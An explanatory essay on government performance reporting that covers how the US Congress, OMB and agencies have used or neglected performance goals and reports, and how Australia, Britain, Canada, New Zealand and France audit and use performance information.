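| Three | Director of OMB | Within 60 days, send Congress recommendations, which could include ending the program or cutting its budget |

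A program could therefore receive more money after two bad years and face termination after three. There is some logic to this, because a training program may miss its target because it has too few teachers or because its methods don't work, and the missed target does not show which.

A more serious weakness was that an agency could avoid the later steps by changing its goals. Agencies revise their goals every year and write new strategic plans each presidential term, so many goals do not last long enough for an agency to miss them three times. An agency could also set an easier target after the first failure. OMB was poorly placed to object because it had cleared the goals itself.

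It is unclear whether OMB ever sent Congress the recommendations due after an agency missed its goals for three years, or how often agencies took the steps required before then. Congress did not require OMB to publish its list of unmet goals, so the public could not easily find out.

Congress repealed all these steps for missed goals in December 2024 and gave no reason in the law. Another section of the law is headed "Repeal of outdated pilot projects", but the line that removed these steps has no such label. The Congressional Record's *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2023* (2024) shows that the Senate passed its version by unanimous consent, without debate. According to CBO's *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2023*, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected most of the provisions to write existing practice into law, which explains the new duties but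 not the repeal.

The annual strategic review, which the same law made compulsory, partly replaces the old steps, because agency leaders can act before their agency misses a target. But the leaders judge their own agency, and Congress receives only a summary. Under the old steps, OMB had to tell the committees which goals each agency had missed, and repeated failure was supposed to lead to proposals that legislators could vote on.

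GAO found in June 2026 that three of the four agencies it examined had not held the new reviews in 2025. In Federal News Network's *The government needs to do more to measure agency performance* (2026), GAO's Lori Atkinson compared going two years without a review to "flying blind".

The Senate's version of the bill required any agency whose Performance Improvement Officer was not a career official to appoint a career deputy. The House amended the bill, and the version that became law left this requirement out. Most large agencies already had such deputies under OMB's guidance, but guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute is to repeal. A career deputy can stay when an administration leaves, and is more likely to remember why the agency dropped a goal.

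### Four kinds of use

Whether Congress uses performance information depends on what counts as use. Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public management, distinguished four kinds of use in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2009). Suppose the invented job-training program reports that 60 percent of its former trainees have jobs, against a target of 70 percent.

- **Purposeful use** means trying to improve the program or to spend money better. A committee might compare training centers and ask why some do well.
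- **Political use** means using the figure to win support. A member who has always opposed the program might cite the 60 percent as proof that it should end.
- **Passive use** means doing the minimum the law requires. The department publishes the figure and nobody acts on it.
- **Perverse use** means gaming the figure, for example by turning away people who are hard to employ.

Arguing over priorities is much of a legislature's work, so political use of the reports can be legitimate despite its bad reputation. If a member's speech forces a program's supporters to explain its results, the committee may learn something. Purposeful and political use are also hard to tell apart in practice, because a legislator who wants to cut a program for ideological reasons will usually say that it doesn't work.

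A performance figure also rarely settles how much money a program should get. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Performance?* (2006), Moynihan had graduate students examine official assessments of federal programs, and they could argue logically from the same material for different conclusions about a program's performance and funding. One legislator could take the 60 percent as a reason to cut the training budget, and another as a reason to hire more teachers. Researchers who look only for cuts after low scores will therefore miss some purposeful use of the figures.

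### What committees did with the early reports

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2012 that the 1993 Act's drafters had intended it especially to serve Congress's own needs. But at a House subcommittee hearing in 2000, Representative Jim Turner of Texas asked for an example of Congress using the Act to make a funding decision. Dat reported in *Congress revisits GPRA's use within government* that none of the witnesses, who included officials from GAO and OMB, could give one.

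This was an early test, since agencies had filed their first performance reports only that spring. Turner said he had asked the question to make the point that using the Act needed to become part of the culture of Congress. Other participants put more of the blame on the agencies. Maurice McTigue of George Mason University's Mercatus Center testified that the reports did not contain complete or appropriate information. The subcommittee's chairman, Stephen Horn, said much work remained before the reports could become a significant tool for dividing up the budget.

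Both explanations can be right, and each problem makes the other worse. When reports leave out what committees need, committees have little reason to study them, which gives agencies little reason to improve them.

Twelve years later, GAO still described much the same problem in a guide for legislators. It wrote that agencies' performance information did not always reach the interested people in Congress, and that what did reach them could be late or poorly presented. On some subjects involving several agencies, the information did not exist.

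GAO found 45 employment programs for people with disabilities in nine agencies, many offering similar services to similar people. The number and type of outcome measures varied greatly among programs. A committee that wanted to move money from the least effective programs to the most effective would have no common basis for comparing them, even after reading every agency's report.

Appropriations committees also have reason to neglect the reports because they control agencies largely by limiting spending on particular items. Several agencies reorganized their budget requests around performance goals in the early 2000s. GAO reported in 2005 that appropriations staff supported the general idea but worried about losing the familiar figures on workload and costs. A committee that trades a spending limit for an outcome target loses some of its power, because the agency then decides how to reach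 the target.

Congress used the 2010 amendments to try to interest committees earlier, through consultations on strategic plans. According to GAO's guide, the Senate committee behind the amendments stressed that agencies should consult while drafting a plan, not after finishing it. The committee set the minimum at one consultation every two years so that each new Congress would have a say. Consultations give a committee a chance to ask for the figures it wants, but it still has to find the time, and the majority and minority may want different figures.

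### The Program Assessment Rating Tool

President George W. Bush's administration tried a more direct approach. From 2002 to 2008, OMB graded about 1,000 federal programs with the Program Assessment Rating Tool, usually called PART. For each program, OMB's budget examiners and the agency answered about 25 questions, most of them with a yes or a no. OMB turned the answers into a score out of 100:

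| Part of the questionnaire | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Purpose and design | 20% |
| Strategic planning | 10% |
| Management | 20% |
| Results | 50% |

OMB rated a program "effective" if it scored 85 or higher, "moderately effective" if it scored 70 to 84, "adequate" if it scored 50 to 69, and "ineffective" if it scored below 50. It rated a program "results not demonstrated," regardless of score, if the program lacked acceptable measures or data.

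The weights let good administration make up for poor results. A program with full marks for purpose, planning and management scored 50 points even if it earned nothing for results, and could in principle be rated "adequate" as long as it had proper performance measures. A program with the same results but half marks in the other three areas would score 25 and be rated "ineffective". The grade alone did not show how much of the score came from results.

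*Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (2006), by John Gilmour and David Lewis, examined how the scores of 234 programs affected the president's budget for fiscal 2004. Programs with better scores tended to receive better budget proposals in departments traditionally associated with the Democratic Party, but scores seemed to matter little in other departments. This suggests that the White House used the scores both purposefully and politically. The study did not cover what Congress agreed to.

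*Congressional Use of the Program Assessment Rating Tool* (2008), by Velda Frisco and Odd Stalebrink, used a search of congressional documents and found that legislators had made only limited use of the tool's ratings. Such a search can miss a staff member who reads a rating and never mentions it. It can also count a passing reference that influenced nobody, so it measures attention better than influence.

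GAO's interviews with committee staff in 2005 help explain Congress's limited use of the ratings. Staff had concerns about the tool and about how OMB chose programs and judged the evidence. They said they would be more likely to use the ratings if OMB consulted them early on which programs to assess and explained its methods. OMB had designed the tool without Congress, the same mistake that GAO blamed for the failure of the Johnson and Carter budget systems.

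A dispute over the Community Development Block Grant, which gives cities and states money for local projects ranging from housing to sewers, shows why the consultation mattered. OMB rated the program ineffective, partly because it considered the purpose unclear, and in 2005 the administration proposed replacing it and other programs with a smaller one in the Commerce Department. Congress kept the grant. Supporters could reasonably argue that Congress had meant local governments to choose their own projects, which makes a single national outcome hard to define. OMB could also reasonably reply that nobody could tell whether the money did much good.

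The episode is therefore weak evidence that Congress ignores performance, because the vote would look the same whether legislators rejected OMB's idea of the program's purpose or were protecting money that reached their districts. The Obama administration stopped using the tool in 2009.

### Committees that did use performance data

GAO's 2012 guide describes three efforts in which legislators used performance information and pressed agencies to improve:

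- **Immigration benefits.** U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services was changing the way it processed applications, and GAO compared the agency's 2007 plan for the change with established good practice.
- **Global HIV/AIDS.** Congress renewed the American program against the epidemic in 2008 and wrote numerical aims into the law, including the prevention of 12 million new infections.
- **Improper payments.** These are payments that the government should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. A 2002 law required agencies to estimate them, and Congress strengthened the requirements in 2010.

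GAO chose the cases from its earlier work because Congress had played an active part in them. They were meant as illustrations, so they show that committees can use performance data, but not how often they do. GAO credited the progress partly to sustained attention from the executive branch.

In each of these examples, Congress was pursuing a particular problem and relied on more than the general performance report, which may explain why it paid attention. Congress passed a separate law to get the estimates of improper payments. GAO presented two similar cases to congressional staff. In 2004 Congress set deadlines for processing security clearances, and in 1998 it set a goal that 80 percent of tax returns be filed electronically by 2007.

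Committees are probably more likely to use a number they have asked for. They know why they wanted it, and the agency can't easily drop it when priorities change. But Congress can write only a limited number of targets into law, and a target fixed by statute is hard to correct if it turns out to be bad.

### OMB's withdrawal of its guidance

In the last weeks of President Trump's first term, OMB cited Congress's lack of interest as an argument against the whole reporting system. On December 23, 2020, it removed from Circular A-11 the part that tells agencies how to carry out the Act. According to Johnson, a reporter at the technology news site MeriTalk, OMB said in a memorandum that Congress had not held a hearing focused on performance data "for years", and that this had been true under presidents of both parties. OMB also said that people viewed agencies' raw financial data 30 times more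 often than their performance data.

Federal News Network reported that the administration had suspended the requirement to set goals and share progress. OMB had no power to do that because the requirement is in the statute. Three weeks later, Russell Vought, then OMB's director, made this clear in *Implementation of Performance Management Statutes* (Vought, 2021), which told agencies to keep following the law and the deadlines in earlier guidance.

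Vought argued that there was "scant evidence of benefit" for the time and money agencies spent on compliance. He said Congress and the public had "turned a blind eye" to the information, and senior officials struggled to use it because its quality was questionable. He wanted agencies to track fewer goals, with no more than two priority goals each, and to identify programs whose performance they could not feasibly measure. OMB would then consider letting those programs describe their performance in another form.

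Some of this criticism was fair. A department with hundreds of goals can hide its failures among them, and the cost of a report nobody reads is hard to defend. It was also sensible to allow descriptions instead of numbers for work that is hard to quantify, an option Congress had provided in 1993.

The evidence that Congress neglected the reports was weaker than it seemed. A committee can use a performance figure at a hearing on another subject, as happened when legislators questioned the heads of the Social Security Administration and the IRS about telephone waits. Page views are also a poor measure of a report's influence, because one appropriations aide who reads a table may matter more than a thousand casual visitors. If Congress was neglecting the reports because the data were poor, reducing the guidance on how to check the data was unlikely to help.

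Vought issued his memorandum on January 15, 2021, five days before the presidency changed hands. On March 24, OMB's acting director, Robert Fairweather, restored the deleted guidance in full. *Update to Implementation of Performance Management Statutes* (Fairweather, 2021) also canceled most of Vought's memorandum, including the limit on priority goals, but kept a pilot project for an inventory of federal programs.

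Fairweather's main reason was that the removal threatened to disrupt planning across the government. Agencies had to send OMB their draft strategic objectives and priority goals by June 4, 2021. He wrote that the work was critical to defining the outcomes the government wanted, improving services and being open about results. In the memorandum, he did not dispute Vought's claim that Congress ignored the data. He also told agencies to match their goals to the new president's priorities, including the pandemic, equity and climate change, so the restored system served the White House at least as directly as it served Congress.

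The guidance was gone for only three months, too short a time to show whether agencies would have reported less or better without it. Vought returned as OMB director in 2025, and that August OMB again issued detailed performance guidance.

### How much federal managers use the figures

Agency managers have a more practical use for performance information than legislators do. A manager who learns that one office takes twice as long as another to process a claim can move staff or change a procedure the same week. GAO has surveyed federal managers about their use of performance information since 1997.

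For many years the answers showed little progress. In 2013 GAO reported that the share of managers who made heavy use of performance information to coordinate their work with other organizations had not risen since 1997. An estimated 23 percent said they coordinated such work only to a small extent or not at all. All 24 large agencies were holding the quarterly reviews that Congress required in 2010, but only about a third of managers were even somewhat familiar with them, partly because the reviews cover a few priority goals that don't involve most managers' programs.

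GAO's 2017 survey again found no general improvement in how much managers used performance information to make decisions, but its 2020 survey found an increase across the government. In September 2025, GAO wrote that OMB and agencies had made greater use of this information in decision-making. The surveys rely on managers' own accounts, and few managers would want to admit ignoring evidence. That bias should affect every survey in a similar way, so the rise in 2020 is more believable than the level in any one year.

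Researchers have used GAO's surveys to study whether the Act itself led managers to use performance information. In *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012), Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu examined the answers from 2000 and 2007. Managers who were more involved in work under the Act or the rating tool were generally no more likely than others to use performance information to run their programs, but they were more likely to use it to refine their goals and measures.

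Managers made more purposeful use of the data when their leaders were committed to results, when their supervisors regularly discussed performance with them, and when they could connect a measure to something they could change.

The 2010 amendments seem to have worked better. In *Performance Management Routines That Work?* (2016), Moynihan and Alexander Kroll used the 2013 survey and found that managers with more exposure to the new priority goals and quarterly reviews reported using performance data more. This fits the earlier finding, because quarterly reviews require leaders and staff to discuss the figures. But managers who already liked data may have been more likely to take part in the reviews or remember them, so the study does not prove that the reviews caused the difference.

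*Institutionalizing Performance Management* (Hollandsworth 2022) found that some agencies used performance information only at headquarters and only as far as the law required, while others embraced it voluntarily. In Moynihan's terms, the Act can compel passive use, but purposeful use depends on leaders.

Managers' use of the performance figures also cannot replace Congress's use of them. A manager can skillfully use the figures to reach a target that no longer fits the statute, and can want better results from the current policy without ever asking whether Congress intended it.

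### Waiting for complaints

Legislators may have a good reason to leave the reports unread. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways of supervising an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, which includes reading annual performance reports, Congress examines a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations of legislative goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that help citizens and interest groups notice violations, complain about them and seek a remedy.

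McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to routinely inspecting agencies ("police patrols"). Routine inspections take time and often find nothing voters care about, whereas a member who fixes a constituent's problem can claim the credit. Relying on complaints also means that people outside Congress do much of the work of monitoring agencies.

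They also argued that fire alarms may control agencies better than patrols. A patrol covers only a sample of an agency's work, so it misses many violations. And because Congress often states its goals vaguely, officials and legislators may not know whether an action violates them until someone objects. The complaint then lets Congress say more precisely what it meant. On this view, critics who saw few patrols had wrongly concluded that Congress neglected oversight.

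The Social Security Administration's telephone service supports part of their case. Callers knew they were waiting, knew which agency was responsible and could tell their representatives. Senator Warren's challenge, not the performance report, revealed the callback waits. But the published average gave her a specific figure to dispute, so the requirement to report a number made her challenge more effective.

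Complaints can also reach Congress too late, as they did before the housing department scandal that helped lead to the Act. Developers with political connections had obtained subsidies and had no reason to complain.

A complaint system works well when the people affected know that something has gone wrong, can identify the agency responsible, and have the time and confidence to object before the damage is permanent. It fails in several common situations:

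- **The victim doesn't know.** A training center that favors applicants with recent work experience need not tell the others why it rejected them.
- **The harm appears late.** The patients at the English eye clinic could not tell that a canceled appointment would cost them their sight.
- **The person affected gains.** Few people write to Congress to report that the government has paid them too much.
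- **The victim has little political influence.** People with HIV in other countries have no representative in Congress.

The last two situations match two of GAO's three examples of committees using performance data. Congress would have reason to rely on figures where it can't expect complaints, but the match may be a coincidence, since GAO picked the cases for other reasons.

Even when people complain, the complaints may not reveal a pattern. Suppose an agency rejects 100,000 applications for benefits in a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 5 percent of the people it wrongly rejected write to their House member, they send 100 letters. If 1 percent of the other 98,000 write, they send 980. The 435 House offices then receive an average of about two and a half letters each, and fewer than one letter in ten comes from someone the agency wrongly rejected.

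Suppose the number of wrong rejections doubles to 4,000. The total number of letters rises about 7 percent, from 1,080 to 1,160. No single office would notice the change, and members who handled each letter diligently might still conclude that the agency was working normally. A yearly check of a random sample of decisions would reveal the increase much more clearly. If auditors reviewed 2,000 rejections each year, they could expect to find about 40 errors in the first year and 80 in the second.

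Legislators can therefore learn the most from performance reports about problems that draw few complaints, provided that agencies measure the right things. Agencies and OMB have little incentive to choose those measures, because they can use a target for telephone waits to respond to complaints legislators already hear, while an accuracy target may reveal errors nobody has complained about. Consistent with this, the Social Security Administration dropped its accuracy target for disability claims but kept its target for telephone waits.

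## Equivalents in other countries

In the United States, agencies and OMB choose the measures, and the Act does not require an auditor to check the published results. Public auditors in Australia and New Zealand examine reported results as well as accounts. Britain has replaced its performance system several times, which was easy because no law had created it.

| | Who sets the goals | Basis of the duty | Who audits the results | What the legislature does |
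|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agencies, cleared by OMB | Statute | No routine audit | Committees seldom use the reports |
| Australia | Head of each organization | Statute | Auditor-General, at a minister's request | A joint committee examines the audits |
| United Kingdom | Departments with the Treasury and Cabinet Office | Government policy | Nobody now; data systems only until 2010 | Committees have asked for plans that ministers kept internal |
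| Canada | Departments, with ministers' approval | Cabinet policy | No routine audit | Receives plans alongside spending requests |
| New Zealand | Departments and their ministers | Statute | Auditor-General | Committees review departments every year |
| France | Ministries | Organic law | No certification of results | Debates a budget with the targets attached |

### Australia's plans and audits

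Australia's Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 created a planning and reporting cycle much like the American one. Each department or agency publishes a corporate plan that states its purposes, its key activities, and how it will measure its performance. After the financial year ends on June 30, it reports its results in an annual performance statement. The head of the organization decides what to measure, under rules that call for a mix of output, efficiency and effectiveness measures. The first statements covered 2015–16.

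Australia's Auditor-General, who reports to Parliament, can audit these performance statements if the finance minister or the responsible minister asks. The program began with six organizations for 2021–22. For 2024–25, the finance minister asked for audits of 21 organizations, which accounted for more than 85 percent of the government's revenue and spending. The Australian National Audit Office's *Performance Statements of Major Australian Government Entities* (2026) reports the results.

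The auditors ask three questions about each organization:

- Are its activities, measures and targets suitable for judging whether it achieves its purposes?
- Do its records support and explain the results?
- Does the statement present its performance fairly, with the bad results as well as the good?

The auditors who checked the Social Security Administration's telephone figures dealt mainly with the second question. Under the Australian approach, auditors can also object to an accurate figure because it measures the wrong thing or because the statement leaves out something important.

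Auditors report problems at an interim stage so that organizations can fix them before signing their statements. In the latest round, auditors had 85 open findings at that stage, and organizations resolved 52 of them by the end. The auditors finished with 65 open findings and rated 14 of them significant, 16 moderate and 35 minor. Half of the significant and moderate findings concerned accuracy and reliability, usually because an organization could not produce enough evidence for a result.

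Auditors issue a clean conclusion or, if readers cannot rely on an important part of the statement, a qualified one. They may also add an "emphasis of matter" to point readers to something they should know, without changing the conclusion.

| Year | Organizations audited | Qualified conclusions | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 2022–23 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 2023–24 | 14 | 5 | 36% |
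| 2024–25 | 21 | 6 | 29% |

The share of organizations with qualified conclusions fell in 2024–25 only because seven new organizations were audited, and just one of them received a qualified conclusion. The five organizations with qualified conclusions in 2023–24 received them again, so the rate among the 14 audited in both years stayed at 36 percent. However, the share of measures behind the qualifications fell from 10 percent to 4 percent. The six organizations with qualified conclusions in 2024–25 were the tax office, the disability insurance agency, the National Indigenous Australians Agency, and the departments of health, home affairs and veterans' affairs.

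Annual reports include auditors' reports on financial statements but not those on performance statements, which Australia's finance minister presents to Parliament separately. The minister presented the latest ones on December 4, 2025, about two months after most organizations had signed their statements. The Australian National Audit Office has suggested that the Department of Finance consider requiring the two kinds of auditors' reports to appear together.

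### What a clean audit can leave in place

The 21 organizations reported 504 results and met the target for 300 of them, or 60 percent. The Australian National Audit Office warns against drawing strong conclusions from that count, and its examples support the warning.

Services Australia, which pays social security benefits and runs the public health insurance program, aims to process at least 90 percent of its work on time. It reported 92.4 percent for 2024–25 and rated the target achieved. The results for the four kinds of work were very different:

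| Work | Processed on time |
|---|---|
| Health | 92.4% |
| Social security | 85.9% |
| Emergency payments | 77.0% |
| Child support payments | 52.3% |

Automated health processing made up 98.8 percent of the work counted. Services Australia would therefore have scored at least 91.2 percent and met its target even if it had processed every social security, emergency and child support case late.

Services Australia published this breakdown, and the auditors did not qualify their conclusion on its statement. Their decision is defensible because a careful reader could see the weak results. But a legislator who read only the summary would have seen that the service met its target, without learning that almost half of child support payments were late.

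Targets can also stay low despite an audit. The Department of Veterans' Affairs had 12 measures of how quickly it handled claims, and its target for each was to meet the time standard in only half of cases. It raised the targets to 90 percent for 2025–26. Two other departments counted results below their published targets as "met". Home Affairs accepted 97.5 percent of the target, and the infrastructure department accepted 95 percent. The auditors drew attention to this in an emphasis of matter for both departments.

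The same label can also cover very different results. The health department aimed to reduce the rate of preventable hospital admissions in 27 of its regions in 2023–24 and in 28 the next year. The rate fell in 24 regions the first year and in only two the second, but the result was "not met" both times. In its statement, the department suggested that a decline in complex care by family doctors might be responsible, which is more useful to a legislator than the label.

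The auditors also compared performance with funding, which organizations rarely do themselves. In one area of its work, the Department of Veterans' Affairs met 11 of 30 targets in 2022–23 and 8 of 30 in 2024–25. Over the same period, its budgeted staff rose by 870 and its funding by A$124 million. The increases were smaller, at 497 staff and A$36 million, when measured from a second budget in October 2022, which had raised the 2022–23 figures after a change of government. The department also had more claims to handle, and more complicated ones. Still, seeing both sets of figures together could help a committee ask better questions.

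Agencies can set very different targets for similar work. Australia's employment department wanted at least 15 percent of participants in its main program to reach 26 weeks in work, and missed that target with 11.7 percent. The National Indigenous Australians Agency wanted 4 percent from its own program and met that target with 4.1 percent. The program that missed its target therefore had the higher percentage. Neither agency necessarily did better, because the two programs serve different people and the second works in remote places with few jobs.

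### How the Australian Parliament uses the audits

Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit follows the program closely. The Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee reports on Commonwealth performance reporting inquiry* (2023) describes the committee's inquiry into the first full round. The inquiry covered how the auditors worked and how government reorganizations affected reporting. The Australian National Audit Office published its latest results on February 5, 2026, and presented them at a Senate hearing four days later.

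This is more regular attention than Congress gives to American performance reports, but much of it goes to the quality of the reporting rather than to using the results to change a program or its budget.

The same committee also has a say in whether the audits can continue at their present scale. In May 2026, it supported giving the audit office another A$10.5 million a year, without which the office would find it increasingly hard to meet its legal obligations (Burns, 2026). Audit costs fell by 20 percent across the 14 organizations audited in both of the last two years. The audit of the Treasury cost A$126,240 in 2024–25, less than half its cost two years earlier.

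### Britain's Public Service Agreements

Between 1998 and 2010, the British government set its main priorities through Public Service Agreements. During spending reviews, which set budgets for about three years, departments promised the Treasury results such as less child poverty in return for funding. No statute required these agreements or the English hospital waiting targets of the same period.

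In November 2002 a Treasury minister told Parliament that the government had invited the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, to check the data systems behind the targets (Hansard, 2002). The National Audit Office's *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010) reviews the results. The table combines these results with the 2004 figure from an earlier National Audit Office review.

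| Spending review | Targets or indicators | Share with a specific target | Data systems fit for purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 560 | 55% | Not checked |
| 2000 | 160 | 53% | Not checked |
| 2002 | 127 | 56% | 30% |
| 2004 | 106 | 53% | About 50% |
| 2007 | 152 | 26% | 58% |

In 2007 the British Treasury told departments to avoid specific targets, which set a level to reach by a date, unless they were confident that these were the best way to get results. Departments could instead compare Britain with other countries, set milestones, or aim to move a figure in the right direction.

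The auditors thought this reduced perverse incentives, but it made success harder to judge. For 36 percent of the 2007 indicators, they found the basis for claiming success unclear or open to dispute. If a department promises only to reduce teenage pregnancies, for example, it can claim success for a very small reduction.

The British checks were narrower than the Australian audits. The National Audit Office examined whether each data system covered the indicator, worked reliably and led to clear reporting. It did not say whether the published results were correct or whether the government had chosen sensible goals. A system rated "fit for purpose" could still produce a wrong figure, although good controls made that less likely.

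Even so, the auditors found some basic mismatches between indicators and their data. One indicator was supposed to track the efficiency of the criminal justice system, but its data covered budgeted rather than actual spending and did not compare costs with the number of offences brought to justice. The Foreign Office relied on its own staff abroad to judge whether international institutions were getting better at preventing conflict. After the auditors objected, it had the staff's answers reviewed by panels that included an outside expert and officials from other departments.

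Sound data were also sometimes of little use for judging the government's own effect. The indicators for reducing the impact of conflict around the world all had data systems that were fit for purpose, but none could show how much of any change was due to Britain. Another indicator tracked projected global carbon dioxide emissions up to 2050, over which one British department has little influence. This problem grew after 1998 as outcomes made up a larger share of the indicators, a change American reformers also wanted. Only 15 percent of the 2007 indicators measured outputs, and departments did not have to publish what those outputs cost.

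From 2007, departments also set objectives for their work outside the government's top priorities, but these received less care. Only 44 percent of the 547 data systems used for them were fit for purpose, and 17 percent were unfit.

The United Kingdom's new coalition government abolished Public Service Agreements in June 2010 (Williams, 2010, *PSA replacements must link spending to performance, says NAO*). The National Audit Office published its review of the agreements the following month, too late for its advice to improve them.

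### Outcome delivery plans and after

Several other planning systems followed. The latest to have a full set of departmental plans began in 2021. According to *Outcome Delivery Plans*, the UK government's account of this system, each department had priority outcomes, a strategy for achieving them and provisional measures of progress. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, developed it with the departments. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2021* added new measures where the existing ones were weak or slow.

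The government published summaries of the plans only once, in July 2021. A spokesperson told Civil Service World that it withheld the 2022–23 plans so that departments could concentrate on those for 2023–24. It then kept the 2023–24 plans internal too, which ministers said would help departments focus on the prime minister's five priorities (Markson 2023, *‘Wholly unconvincing’*).

William Wragg, who chaired the House of Commons committee on public administration, replied that he could not see how publishing a strategy would interfere with carrying it out. Ministers pointed out that departments would still cover their plans in their annual reports, but these contained much less detail. The committee could ask the government to reconsider, but it had no law to cite. An American committee in the same position could have cited a statutory deadline, though this might not have helped.

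The Institute for Government's *Outcome delivery plans* argued in 2022 for keeping and improving the system. The Labour government elected in 2024 instead published its Plan for Change that December, with milestones for each of its national "missions".

Legislators soon asked how they could check progress. One requested a yearly report with auditable figures for every milestone and explanations of any delay or revision. The minister replied that the milestones would allow the public to track progress, according to Parallel Parliament's *Departmental Coordination* (2025). Another legislator asked whether departments still had to write internal outcome delivery plans. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025), described the Plan for Change without addressing the question. In an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a member of the Commons asked in July 2025 about a promised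 tracking dashboard that had not yet appeared. By February 2026, ministers were responding to a request for an update by pointing to the official statistics listed at the back of the plan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026).

Those statistics are a safeguard because departments publish them under professional rules that ministers do not control. But each reader has to find the relevant series, match it to a milestone and judge whether progress is fast enough, which the government could do once for everybody.

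Parts of the 2021 approach remain. The Cabinet Office's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) still describes the department's achievements against five priority outcomes. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office made Antonia Romeo, the country's top civil servant, responsible for ensuring that departments had delivery plans and for holding their senior officials to account. This supervision takes place inside the government and need not produce anything that Parliament can read.

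The newest public targets are about money. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports that departments found £16 billion in efficiencies and savings, or 4.1 percent of the relevant budgets, against a target of 2 percent. From 2026–27 the large departments will report on efficiency in their annual reports. About £7.2 billion of the total was "savings", which include lower demand, policy changes and decisions to drop planned spending. Efficiencies in the usual sense, meaning the same output for less money or more output for the same money, came to £9.2 billion. The housing and local government department reported £588 million in savings and £7 million in efficiencies. The Treasury deserves credit for separating the two, since a single figure would have made cancelled work look like better management.

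By December 2026 Britain had another prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had a 10-year plan. The Institute for Government's *Andy Burnham's 10-year plan* argues that the plan still needs "delivery architecture", meaning the systems to carry it out across government.

### Canada's timing problem

Canadian departments publish a plan for each financial year, which starts on April 1, and a results report after it ends. The Treasury Board, a committee of the cabinet, requires both under its 2016 Policy on Results. Departments choose their indicators and targets with their ministers' approval. As in Britain, the government could change the duty without a vote in Parliament, because it rests mainly on cabinet policy. But the Canadian documents have been much more durable than the British ones.

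In Canada, no auditor routinely checks the reported results. The Auditor General once had a legal duty to assess the performance reports of a few agencies, but Parliament ended that duty for two of them in a 2012 budget law.

The timing of the reports also limits their use in reviewing spending. House of Commons committees usually have until May 31 to examine the government's main spending requests, and if a committee does nothing, the House treats the requests as reported back. Results reports normally come out in the autumn, so the latest results a committee has in May are for a year that ended 14 months earlier. The departmental plan is current, but it gives only intended results.

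Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyzes public finances for legislators, has repeatedly pressed for earlier publication of year-end information. Committees might still not read the reports, but they can't use results that are published after they make their spending decisions.

### New Zealand and France

New Zealand has been auditing performance information the longest. Its departments have had to report on their services since the Public Finance Act of 1989, and the Auditor-General examines that information along with the accounts. Parliamentary committees then review each department's performance, with advice from the Auditor-General's staff.

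New Zealand also has a formal accounting standard for reporting on services, issued in 2017. The standard is general so that organizations can describe their work in a way that makes sense to them and avoid unnecessary cost. This makes agencies harder to compare, but a detailed standard would require a museum and a prison service to report in the same form. Australia has no such standard, although its accounting board restarted work on one in 2022. After three decades of audits, New Zealand's Auditor-General still called performance a "blurry, elusive concept" in a 2021 paper that the Australian National Audit Office quotes.

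France ties performance to the budget more closely than any of the others. An organic law of 2001, which ranks above ordinary legislation, has governed the whole budget since 2006. Under this law, the government divides spending into broad missions and then into programs. Annexes to the budget bill set out each program's objectives, indicators and targets, and annexes to the bill that closes the year's accounts report the results.

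French legislators receive spending figures and performance targets together. In return for the targets, each program's manager can move funds between purposes within the program, but cannot use money meant for other purposes to increase staff spending. The Court of Accounts, the national audit body, certifies the government's accounts and reviews how each mission spent its money, but it does not certify the performance results. A missed target does not lead to any particular budget decision. The National Assembly's finance committee has held evaluation hearings every year since 2018 to give the results more weight.

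### Whether politicians elsewhere use the figures

Most research on how politicians use performance information comes from local government, where there are many politicians to study and they deal with services directly. Henk ter Bogt surveyed Dutch aldermen, who run municipal departments, and reported in 2004 that many saw little value in the performance figures in official documents and preferred to talk to senior managers. This is reasonable, since an alderman can call in a manager and hear the reasons for a bad result, which a table can't show, but it leaves the alderman dependent on what the manager chooses to mention.

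Norwegian councillors gave a more favorable account in a 2007 study by Jostein Askim. They reported using performance information at several stages of their decisions, and more in fields such as elderly care and education than in cultural affairs or technical services. Both studies rely on politicians' self-reports, and councillors have some reason to exaggerate how much they use the information.

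Experiments avoid that problem by giving politicians figures and asking them to interpret them. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues did this with 954 Danish politicians in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019). Suppose 85 percent of users are satisfied with one provider and 75 percent with another. Nearly everyone can say which did better if the providers are called A and B. But when one is labelled public and the other private, people who dislike the better provider's type are more likely to give the wrong answer.

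In a study of Danish politicians, existing attitudes strongly biased how they read the evidence. The bias grew when they were given more evidence, although the researchers had expected it to shrink. A politician with several figures to choose from can more easily find one that fits an existing view.

In a real debate, unlike in a survey, an opponent may point out that a politician has misread a table, so the bias could be smaller in a committee room. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that publishing more indicators will improve oversight. Auditing the figures would also be of limited help, because the Danish politicians did not doubt that they were true.

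### What independent audit has changed

Audits seem to improve the records behind performance figures. The share of British data systems that were fit for purpose almost doubled over three rounds of checks. In Australia, significant and moderate audit findings fell from 46 across 14 organizations to 30 across 21 in one year. Neither country had a comparable group of departments without audits, so some of the progress might have happened anyway. The British auditors noticed that systems improved when departments kept using them, while new systems had the same faults as earlier ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from keeping measures in place long enough to fix them.

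There is much less evidence that audits have improved performance itself. Ten Australian organizations that were audited in each of the three years to 2024–25 met 57 percent of their targets in the first year and 60 percent in the last. The share they missed also rose, from 22 percent to 24 percent. Both shares could rise because fewer results lacked a target or data, so more could be judged. Three years is a short time, and a department that sets harder targets after an audit may meet fewer of them even if its performance improves.

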